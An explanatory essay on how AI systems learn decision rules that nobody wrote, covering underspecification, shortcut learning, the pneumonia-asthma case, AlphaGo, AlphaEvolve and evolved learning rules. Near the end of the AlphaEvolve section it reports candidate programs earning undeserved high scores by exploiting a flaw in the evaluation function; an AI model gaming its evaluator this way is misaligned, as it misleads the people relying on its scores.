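# Whether AI systems make their own decision rules, and who checks those rules before use

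## What is a learned decision rule, and what makes one correct?

A decision rule maps what a system receives to what it decides, such as a loan application to "lend" or "refuse", a scan to a diagnosis, or an email to "spam" or "not spam". For most of the history of computing, people worked out such rules and programmers turned them into code. For many AI systems, developers instead supply examples and a scoring method, and a program searches for a rule that scores well on the examples. A learned rule is one that training or automated search fixes in this way and that no person wrote. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that such rules now affect who gets a job interview, a place on a graduate course or a particular medical treatment.

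Written rules can be wrong too, but someone reading them may find the mistake. A learned rule is usually judged by its score on a test, and a rule can score very well and still fail in use.

### Rules that people write

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, is an example of the older approach. Its first version had 200 rules, and Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives examples. One rule is roughly that if an organism's identity is not known for certain, and it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. The strength of this inference is set at 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. Another rule excludes five named drugs for any patient with meningitis. A doctor who thinks that rule is medically wrong can point to it and ask for a change.

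Getting such rules out of experts was slow. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking the doctors to tell all they knew was useless because they were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. The team instead discussed difficult patients with them one at a time, pressed them to justify each question or decision, and encoded the inferences that came out. Programs like MYCIN are known as expert systems. According to the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, they gave way to a different method partly because experts could not explain their own reasoning. In that method, people label examples and an algorithm learns how best to predict the label.

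The legal boundary between AI and other software is slightly different. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count expert systems as AI even though people wrote their rules. They exclude software that only executes fixed instructions, such as a database filter, and some very simple predictors that technically learn from data, such as one that always forecasts the historical average price.

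### What people choose and what training settles

Suppose a lender wants a learned rule. Its staff first choose a target, which is what the rule should predict. They may choose "repaid in full", which is easy to look up, although the lender may care about profit or keeping customers out of trouble. They also choose which past loans to use as data and which facts to include about each. They then choose a type of model, meaning a formula with some of its numbers left open. A very simple one multiplies income by one number, adds a second number if the customer applied at a branch, and approves the loan if the total exceeds a third. A neural network is a far larger formula of the same general kind, with up to billions of open numbers, or weights, arranged in layers. The staff also choose the objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve, such as the number of past loans the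 formula gets right or some smoother measure of error.

The computer then sets the weights. Training a network usually starts from random weights. The program runs past cases through the formula and measures the error. For every weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce that error, and it moves the weight a little in the better direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. The formula with its final weights is the decision rule. Nobody decided how much income should count relative to the place of application. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* says that people may exercise discretion over which criteria go in, but the weighting is "dictated entirely" by the goal of predicting the target accurately. People therefore debate whether the target is the right one instead of how much each criterion should count.

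The correct answers used in training can come from human judgments. For example, a program can learn to give essays the same marks that teachers gave, but it may do this by rewarding long words, which the teachers did not do. Language models need no human labels at first, because they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the text itself contains the right answer.

In all of these, the objective can differ from the purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents with few failures. Its intended purpose is to help a certain department with certain tasks. Fulfilling that purpose also depends on which documents and questions the staff give it and how it fits into their work.

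### Two rules for the same 200 loans

A decision rule's score can be weak evidence of whether the rule is correct, as an invented example shows. A bank reviews 200 past loans, of which customers repaid 100 and defaulted on 100. Its records include whether each customer's income was above a certain threshold and whether the customer applied at a branch or online.

| Customers | Repaid | Defaulted |
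|---|---|---|
| Higher income, at a branch | 80 | 0 |
| Higher income, online | 10 | 10 |
| Lower income, at a branch | 10 | 10 |
| Lower income, online | 0 | 80 |

Rule A lends to anyone with an income above the threshold. It is right about 90 of the customers who repaid and 90 of those who defaulted, or 180 of the 200 in the test. Rule B lends to anyone who applied at a branch, and it is also right about 180. Accuracy is the share of cases in a given test that a system gets right, so both rules have an accuracy of 90%.

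Next year the bank closes its branches, so everyone applies online. The applicants are otherwise similar, and half would again default. If income still predicts repayment as well as it did before, rule A is right about 180 of 200 applicants. Rule B refuses everyone, so it is right about the 100 who would have defaulted and wrong about the 100 who would have repaid, and its accuracy falls to 50%. The bank may not notice, because it has no repayment records for applicants it refused.

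The bank could not have predicted this from the first year's data. The two rules disagree about the 40 customers in the middle rows of the table, of whom 20 repaid and 20 defaulted, and each rule is right about half of them. Looking only at the people who applied online that year doesn't help either. Rule B refuses all 100 and is right about the 90 who defaulted, and rule A is also right about 90. No rule that uses only these two facts can be right about more than 180 customers. The rules "lend if either condition holds" and "lend only if both hold" are right about 180, as rules A and B are.

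The standard safeguard is a held-out test. Before training, the developers set some cases aside, usually at random, and later score the rule on them. This catches a rule that has merely memorised its examples, but it can't distinguish between the two rules here. If the bank sets aside 50 of the 200 loans, each rule should get about 45 of them right, and any difference between their scores is due to chance.

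A fact about the world separates rule A from rule B. Perhaps branch staff used to talk doubtful customers out of applying, so people who applied at a branch were a better risk. That relation ends once the branches close. A rule is sound if its right answers rest on a relation that will still hold where and when people use the rule. Rule B was accurate but unsound because it relied on the place of application, which was a shortcut, meaning a feature that went with the right answer in the data but would not do so reliably in use. Rule A is sound only if income continues to predict repayment, and the table cannot establish that either.

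### Why finite data leave a choice

The problem in the loan example is general and doesn't depend on its conveniently even numbers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied a case small enough that the possible rules can be counted. Seven yes-or-no facts can combine in 2^7 = 128 ways, and a rule has to answer yes or no to each combination. If a learner is shown the right answers for 64 combinations, the other 64 remain open, so 2^64 rules, roughly 2 × 10^19, fit everything it has seen. For any unseen combination, half of these rules answer yes and half answer no, so a learner that picks among them at random does no better on new cases than a coin flip.

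Real networks often do much better, so something besides the data must determine which rule they learn. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a built-in bias toward simple rules, which a network with random weights is exponentially more likely to express than complicated ones. They then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The networks still fitted all 64 training cases perfectly, but they made markedly more errors on unseen cases when the true rule was simple. Both versions did badly when the true rule was very complex, so the bias helps only when it suits the problem.

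The type of model also has a more direct effect on which rule is learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could sort them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out pictures from the same source could not show which of these rules a network was using. A standard network in which every unit connects to every pixel learned position, and was reduced to guessing when the researchers moved the objects around. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so its design would have prevented it from using position.

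In the bank's case, even the order of the columns in a spreadsheet could determine which rule a program returns. A program that tries each column in turn and keeps the first with the best score returns rule A if the income column comes first and rule B if the branch column does.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many rules that do equally well on held-out cases. Their simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, grows according to

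dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 a day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 a day, as does a β of 0.7 a day with a D of 2 days. The two pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be sick at once at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second. The starting point of the computer's search determines which pair it returns. Forecasters deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients shed virus.

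D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ordinary held-out pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

How much this matters for a given person varies widely. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to classify medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and network. Within each group, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. In the main experiments, only two networks differed significantly in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the networks in a group did not all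 agree ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell task to 50% in one breast-ultrasound task. The 50% figure needs some care, because unanimity among 50 networks is a strict standard and networks with no statistically significant difference in accuracy may still not be equally accurate. In one ultrasound group, measured accuracies differed by as much as 16%, on test sets too small to rule out chance. Networks on the blood-cell task were right about 99% of the time, which left little room for disagreement.

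### What it would take to call a rule correct

If accuracy on past cases is not enough, the bank could write a specification in advance. A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, and somebody can check the system against it. The bank might require that the place of application never change a decision, and that a higher income, with all else equal, never turn an acceptance into a refusal. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range, whereas a test checks only some inputs. Rule A uses only income, so its proof takes one line, but rule B breaks the first requirement.

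However, a proof is only as good as its specification, and a rule that refuses every applicant meets both of the bank's requirements. The range of inputs the proof covers matters too. For networks, proofs often aim to show that small changes to a given input do not change the output. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) ranked networks trained from different seeds by this kind of robustness on two separate test sets, then compared the rankings. The correlation between the two sets was never below 96.6% for handwritten digits, but it was as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars. A network that ranked high on the first set of frost images could therefore easily rank lower on the second.

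Validation is the wider task of checking that a model is fit for its intended use. (Machine-learning engineers use the term "validation set" more narrowly, for held-out cases used to compare models during development.) Fitness depends on the use. A skin-cancer detector should above all miss few cancers, while a filter for job applications should not put protected groups at a disadvantage, and a single accuracy figure may hide either failure. In a request quoted by Frohnapfel and colleagues, the European Commission asks the bodies that write technical standards to understand accuracy as the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed, and warns them not to confuse this with "statistical accuracy".

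What the rule is, whether it is right for the use, and who is responsible for judging that are separate questions. The bank could know exactly what rule B is and still not know that it will fail. It could also know that a model is 90% accurate without knowing what rule the model applies. Agreement between models does not reveal the rule either, because models can reach the same answer in different ways. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that disagree about a case from models that give the same answer using different features. Whether the rule is right for the use depends on next year's applicants, and the old data may contain no information about them.

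Answerability is easy to overlook because automation tends to spread it among different people. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that a decision by software can seem to come from no one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) says that applicants refused by one model have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would accept them. Somebody has to be able to reply. In the example, the analysts can vouch for 180 right answers out of 200, and the managers know that the branches are closing. Rule B goes into use unless the law or the bank's own rules make it somebody's job to put those two facts together.

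## Do AI systems produce rules that nobody specified?

Nobody at the bank in the loan example wrote the rule "lend to anyone who applied at a branch", but it followed from choices the staff had made, so someone could say that they specified it without realising. People were arguing over this before electronic computers existed, partly because "specify" can mean writing a rule down or only setting a goal for a machine to meet. Given a goal, AI systems have produced useful rules that no person had written or foreseen, including a few that beat the best that experts had. People set the goals in all of these cases, and usually made many of the other choices too.

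### Can a machine originate anything?

Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) discusses the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow an analysis but not anticipate any new truth. She expected it to influence science indirectly, because people would have to rearrange formulas to prepare them for the engine and would then see the subject in a new light.

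In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that machines often surprised him. He attributed the view that they cannot to a mistaken assumption that a mind which knows a fact at once knows everything that follows from it. The rules of checkers (draughts), for example, always implied that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, but nobody knew this until Jonathan Schaeffer's team established it by computer in 2007. Turing also asked who could be sure that their own original work had not just grown from a seed planted by teaching. If a machine's output cannot be original because it follows from what people put in, human work may not be original either. He added that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it.

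By 1960 there was a real learning program to argue about. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written one that played checkers, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* it adjusted the coefficients in its evaluation function, the formula that says how good a position is. A much simplified version would be

score = a × (extra pieces) + b × (extra moves available).

Suppose one move leaves the program a piece ahead but with two fewer available moves than its opponent, and another leaves the two sides equal in both. The first scores a − 2b and the second scores 0, so the program chooses the first only if a is more than twice b. As with the lender's formula, a person chooses what to count, but here the values of a and b come from experience of play.

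In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected Lovelace's view, arguing that machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. He granted that the programs could consider only a rigid list of factors, but found originality in their tactics and even in "the detailed weighting of their strategy". He worried that people might understand such a machine too late. For example, if a bottle factory's program aims at maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt, with a stock of unsalable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

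Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. He maintained that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives by rules the programmer specified. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported Samuel's explanation that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He said it used no information or technique unknown to people. He expected future programs to modify their own rules, and even to program other machines, but only after somebody had shown them how to proceed. Samuel (1981) held the same view two decades later. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, he called Wiener's later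 fears an "almost paranoid obsession".

Samuel and Wiener did not disagree about how the program worked. Everything in it followed from what Samuel had put in and the games it played. That is true of any program that runs as written, however astonishing its output, so it doesn't show whether anyone knew the resulting rule. Wiener was concerned with whether people would know the rule in time to act. Both men could be right, because the weights could come entirely from Samuel's input and the program's games without Samuel having known what they would be.

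### Early rules from data

In the 1970s, programs began to produce rules that specialists could read and judge. One of them, Meta-DENDRAL, produced rules for mass spectrometry, in which an instrument breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. Chemists use rules about which bonds break to identify the molecule from those masses. An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, applied such rules, but chemists had to supply them. Meta-DENDRAL took molecules of known structure with their measured spectra and searched for rules of the form "a bond in this chemical setting breaks". It kept candidates that accounted for many of the observed fragments and predicted few that were absent, then refined them. Bruce Buchanan and colleagues published the results, including new rules for three families of steroids, in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. Chemists had given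 the program its vocabulary of atoms and bonds and some assumptions about which breaks were plausible, but not the rules themselves.

In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared a plant pathologist's rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases with rules that a program called AQ11 derived from 290 diagnosed cases. On 340 further cases, the learned rules put the right disease first 97.6% of the time, versus 71.8% for the expert's rules.

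The program didn't necessarily know more about soybeans than the pathologist, whose rules contained only what an expert could put into words, a limit that MYCIN's builders had also met. People had also chosen the plant and weather features that the program could use. The extra cases were held out from training but came from the same collection, so they couldn't show how well the rules would work on farms in another region. Still, nobody had written the better set of rules, and anyone who knew the crop could read it.

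### AlphaGo and move 37

The best-known example of a machine departing from expert practice is the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from David Silver, a member of DeepMind's team. AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn from a young age to play that kind of move only on the third or fourth line, and some people watching thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver regards the move as a new idea that has since become part of human knowledge of Go.

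A single move is weak evidence of a rule, and AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, so its 40 days of training are more informative. According to Silver, it first discovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries. It later dropped some of them for sequences that people did not know and that leading players now study. Since AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy, its joseki must have come from the search itself. The fact that it found them also suggests that its later departures were more than oddities.

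DeepMind's researchers supplied the rules of Go, the design of the network and the search, and the objective of winning. In Go, this objective is almost the same as the purpose, because only winning counts and the rules determine who has won. Lenders and hospitals rarely have an objective that matches their purpose so closely.

Dharna and colleagues also describe the poker program Libratus, which beat champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" that were not then part of top-level play. They chose their 26 anecdotes because the outcomes were surprising, so the collection can show that such outcomes happen but not how often.

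### AlphaEvolve: a search through programs

AlphaGo's rule was spread over the weights of neural networks. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, looks for rules in the form of ordinary computer code. It starts from a program that a person has supplied, and then repeats a loop:

1. A component called the prompt sampler puts together a request that includes earlier programs.
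2. Language models answer it with changed versions of the code. A faster model provides many ideas and a stronger one provides fewer but better ones.
3. An evaluator, which is itself a program, runs each version and gives it a score.
4. The versions and their scores go into a database, and a selection procedure picks which of them will appear in later requests.

The method resembles breeding, in that the language models produce varied candidates and the evaluator determines which ones are kept. It needs a task on which a computer can score every candidate.

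One such task was deciding which machine in Google's data centres should run which job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. AlphaEvolve found a short rule of thumb for Borg, the system that makes these assignments. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and, by the company's own measurement, recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Although no person wrote the rule, engineers can read it, which makes it easier to predict and debug.

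AlphaEvolve has also produced mathematical results. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. Two 4×4 matrices can then be multiplied with 49 (7 × 7) by treating each as a 2×2 arrangement of smaller matrices and applying his method twice. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Across more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. The matches are weaker evidence of originality than AlphaGo Zero's joseki, because the known solutions may have been in the language model's training text, but that would not explain the improvements.

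### Rules for learning

People have also used machines to search for the rules that other machines learn by. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to earn more. An update rule, which researchers normally design by hand, determines how the agent's experience changes its weights.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues used a machine search to find a rule for how agents learn. In their system, a separate neural network uses an agent's recent experience to calculate targets for the agent's outputs. They trained many agents in many games and adjusted this network so that agents following its targets earned more reward. The resulting rule outscored all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games, including the one used by MuZero, a leading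 system from DeepMind. It also outscored MuZero on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. The ProcGen result matters more, because a rule tuned only to the Atari games could have done well on them. The rule is stored in a network's weights, so a researcher cannot simply read it.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched for readable update rules with a loop like AlphaEvolve's. The language models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote or combined pieces of training code over ten generations. The researchers scored each candidate by training agents with it five times on each of five simulated control tasks. They then tuned the constants in the two best rules, both from GPT-5.2, and compared the rules on ten tasks with four standard methods designed by people: PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC. Some of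 the average scores are below, where higher is better.

| Task | Part of the search? | Best standard method | First evolved rule | Second evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,988.5 (SAC) | 2,407.9 | 2,103.8 |
| Swimmer | No | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595.3 (SAC) | 1,603.8 | 1,297.6 |

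Across all ten tasks, the better of the two evolved rules beat the best standard method on three, tied on two and lost on five. The large lead on Swimmer is impressive because the search did not include that task. The lead on MountainCar is less certain because PPO's results there varied widely between runs. The scores compared here are the best that agents reached at any point in training, and the agents often did worse later.

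The researchers had banned three familiar mechanisms from the search to push it towards unusual rules. One was bootstrapping, in which an agent learns partly from its own estimate of future rewards. Under the first evolved rule, the agent instead learns a model of its surroundings, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and learns to imitate those plans. When the researchers added bootstrapping to this rule, its best scores fell on all three tasks they tried, although its results became steadier. The rule was therefore more than a poor substitute for bootstrapping. But its parts were familiar, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe their results as new recombinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update.

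### How much the people contribute

The ban on familiar mechanisms shows how people can influence the novelty of what a search finds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of influence in AlphaEvolve. A user must provide a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot alter. Experts inside Google DeepMind spent many months learning which constraints and scores would lead the search to valid solutions.

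Experts used AlphaEvolve to work on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. They got better results when, instead of making the obvious request for a list of positions, they asked for a program that searches for positions within a time limit and let AlphaEvolve improve the starting positions and the search method together. They learned to do this by watching earlier attempts fail, and would not have learned it from an evaluation function.

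Eleven mathematicians from outside the company then used AlphaEvolve for three months, through an interface that had some of this experience built in. They ran more than 2,300 experiments (over 200 each on average) and have since published several papers on the results. Bäuerle and colleagues observed that the mathematicians rarely began with a complete description of what they wanted. They ran an experiment, saw what was wrong with the result, and changed the question. The researchers compare AlphaEvolve to a scientific instrument such as an electron microscope. They had built the interface they were studying, and nobody used AlphaEvolve without such steering for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the success was due to the people, but it does make it hard to describe the results as the machine's unaided work.

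The machine's contribution between human decisions is easier to measure. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. They sorted every code change into nine overlapping types. The most common was tuning, which changes constants but not the method. Changes to a program's basic structure were rarer but had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted in an earlier step.

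Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks and tuned only their constants with a conventional optimisation method, allowing 24 trials for each. Tuning alone matched or beat the full run's best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they could compare the two. On one geometry problem, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. Much of the later search on these tasks was therefore an inefficient way of adjusting numbers. But the first part of the search had produced the method that was tuned, and this test doesn't measure how original that method was. The four systems tested did not include AlphaEvolve.

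Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether anybody specified the final program. They took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and, for each one, gave a language model the same request ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original's score. The request thus accounted for much of the improvement without determining the code, so even a person who had written the whole request might not have known which program the model would return. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar with networks trained from different random seeds.

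### Recombination or new knowledge

This evidence can support a good case for Samuel's view. People chose the goals, built the evaluators and learned from failed attempts how to ask. Language models have already learned many human methods before they start a task, and they often make small adjustments or rearrange known parts. Even the most striking results come from fields where a computer can score a candidate quickly, and people had to notice that a problem could be put in that form.

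Dharna and colleagues argue instead that systems that learn from rewards can do more than interpolate, or fill in gaps between the examples they have seen. Such a system can keep a strategy because it works, even if no human example resembles it. This seems right, and it also reveals a weakness in the claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". At every step, the evaluator adds the result of trying a candidate that nobody had tried. In Go or mathematics, the rules already implied that result, but no one knew it, as with the draw in checkers. Calling the outcome a recombination doesn't settle whether it is new, since much human invention also recombines known parts, which was Turing's point about teaching.

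The two views conflict less than they seem. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications were new to everyone, so they count as new knowledge in the ordinary sense. The case for the evolved update rules is weaker, as the researchers who discovered them say. No system in these examples decided for itself what was worth finding, so the examples don't support a claim of independence in that sense.

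For someone who has to answer for a rule, knowing what it will do matters more than who gets credit for it. Experts at Google DeepMind found that choosing the goal did not tell them the result. Some of AlphaEvolve's candidate programs returned an unexpected type of data, which caused the evaluation function to give them undeserved high scores. On Samuel's principle, the programmers had put that behavior in too, by writing an evaluation function that allowed it, but they discovered it only when they examined the high-scoring programs' behavior.

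## How can a rule be accurate and still wrong?

The AlphaEvolve programs with undeservedly high scores had exploited a fault in the evaluation function. But a rule can also legitimately score well on cases held back from training and still be wrong for the job. The records may reflect what people did about the risk the rule is meant to predict. A feature may occur alongside the real cause in every case collected. A rule may predict well without capturing the law that produced the data, or the score may leave out something users need.

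### Records of earlier decisions

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether computer models could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Treating low-risk patients at home costs less, and most of them are more comfortable there. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The records held 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate and whether they had asthma, and each model used some or all of these facts to predict who would survive. The researchers built the models from 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

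About 11% of the patients died. Among the roughly 30% whom each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

All of these patients had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated that, to use a model for deciding on admission, they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal way to check this would be to send patients home at random, but that would be unethical because some would be seriously ill. The team suggested a trial in which only some doctors would have the model's advice.

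*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method produced if-then rules that people could read. On one of the project's datasets, this method learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner.

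A held-out test can't catch this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test patients have asthma. All 100 go to intensive care, and 5 of them die. Of the other 900 patients, 90 die. A rule that gives asthma patients a 5% risk and everyone else a 10% risk matches the death rates in both groups exactly. Now suppose that 20% of the asthma patients would have died without intensive care. The hospital needs this figure, but a rule that gave it would do worse on the test, because it would predict 20 deaths where the records show 5.

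The test would therefore mark the more useful rule down. A common score for predicted risks is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. Among the asthma patients, the two predictions score as follows, and lower is better:

- Predicting 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- Predicting 20%: 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.07

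If the hospital acts on the 5% figure and sends the asthma patients home, 20 of them die instead of 5. More records of the same kind would not reveal the problem in advance. Neither would external validation (testing a rule on cases from another place, time or population) if the other hospitals also rush asthma patients to intensive care. No hospital with that policy knows how many would die without it, just as the bank in the loan example doesn't know which of its refused applicants would have repaid.

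The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that uses a weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could find the weight for asthma and change it.

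The team knew ways to correct the asthma problem in a network too, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they had not found. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more aggressive treatment.

The team had only indirect evidence that the networks had learned the asthma pattern. They inferred it because a less accurate method had found the pattern in the data, and Caruana says only that he is "pretty sure". Later work still supports the team's caution. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients, it found the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients had also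 received earlier or more aggressive care.

Caruana advises against just deleting the asthma column to fix the problem. Other columns, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, could carry part of the same pattern, and it would be harder to spot there. He prefers to keep the column and edit what the model has learned from it.

He also points out that the asthma rule is right for some purposes. An insurer estimating how many of its customers will die should use it, because asthma patients will go on receiving intensive care. A hospital would have the same data and an equally accurate rule, but would use it to withdraw that care, which is the reason for the patients' low risk.

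### Shortcuts

Asthma is medically connected to pneumonia, but some rules rely on features that have nothing to do with the illness, much as the network in the stars-and-moons task relied on where the shapes appeared.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on the same kind of data, in which the X-rays of infected patients came from different sources than the X-rays of other people. A network could therefore do well by recognising the source. Their networks were almost perfect on held-out images from the same collections and much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks' output depended partly on the letters that technicians add to mark the patient's left or right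 side.

They also warned that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut if the same shortcut happens to work there. An experiment with more recent AI models contains an extreme case of this. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, compared five methods of finding the equation behind a set of measurements, four of which used the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Three of their twelve problems involved predicting the stress in a material from its temperature T and its strain ε, which measures how far it has been stretched. The temperature rose in step with the strain throughout the data:

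T = 273 + 500ε.

This held even in the "out-of-domain" test, which is supposed to check predictions beyond the range of the training data. On one problem, two of the methods that used the language model found the same equation:

stress = 4,319ε⁴ − 305.5ε³ − 195.1ε + 14.00.

It does not mention temperature, yet its error on the out-of-domain test was only about 10⁻¹² on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1. The true law has the form

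stress = c₁ε³ − c₂(T − T₀) + c₃ε³(T − T₀),

and replacing T with 273 + 500ε turns it into the equation that the methods found. The size of the temperature effect can be worked out from the coefficients. The term in ε comes only from c₂, so c₂ = 195.1/500, or about 0.39. The term in ε⁴ comes only from c₃, so c₃ = 4,319/500, or about 8.64. If someone heats the material by 10 degrees while holding the strain at 0.1, the true stress therefore falls by about 3.8 units. The equation without temperature predicts no change.

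Peng and colleagues knew that these data can't separate the two effects, so they gave the methods credit for finding the combined form. A more capable language model would face the same limit unless it already knew the physics. Stretching a sample at a different temperature and measuring the stress would separate the effects.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

Sometimes the data do contain enough information to identify the right law, and a method still returns something else that fits. In one of the chemistry problems, Peng and colleagues wanted the rate at which the amount of a substance, A, changes over time t. AgenticEvolve, their own system, recovered the true form of the law:

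rate = A × (0.0882 ln(t + 2.283) − 0.0728 − 0.9112e^(−0.0890t)).

An existing system, SR-Scientist, returned an equation with no logarithm, consisting of a constant minus three decaying exponentials. The equation's error on the out-of-domain test was below one part in a million. At t = 60, it and the true law both give a rate of about 0.287A. But the logarithm in the true law keeps growing, while the exponentials shrink toward zero and leave the constant, so at t = 1,000 the true law gives about 0.54A and the substitute only 0.35A. Someone who needs predictions only up to t = 60 could use either equation.

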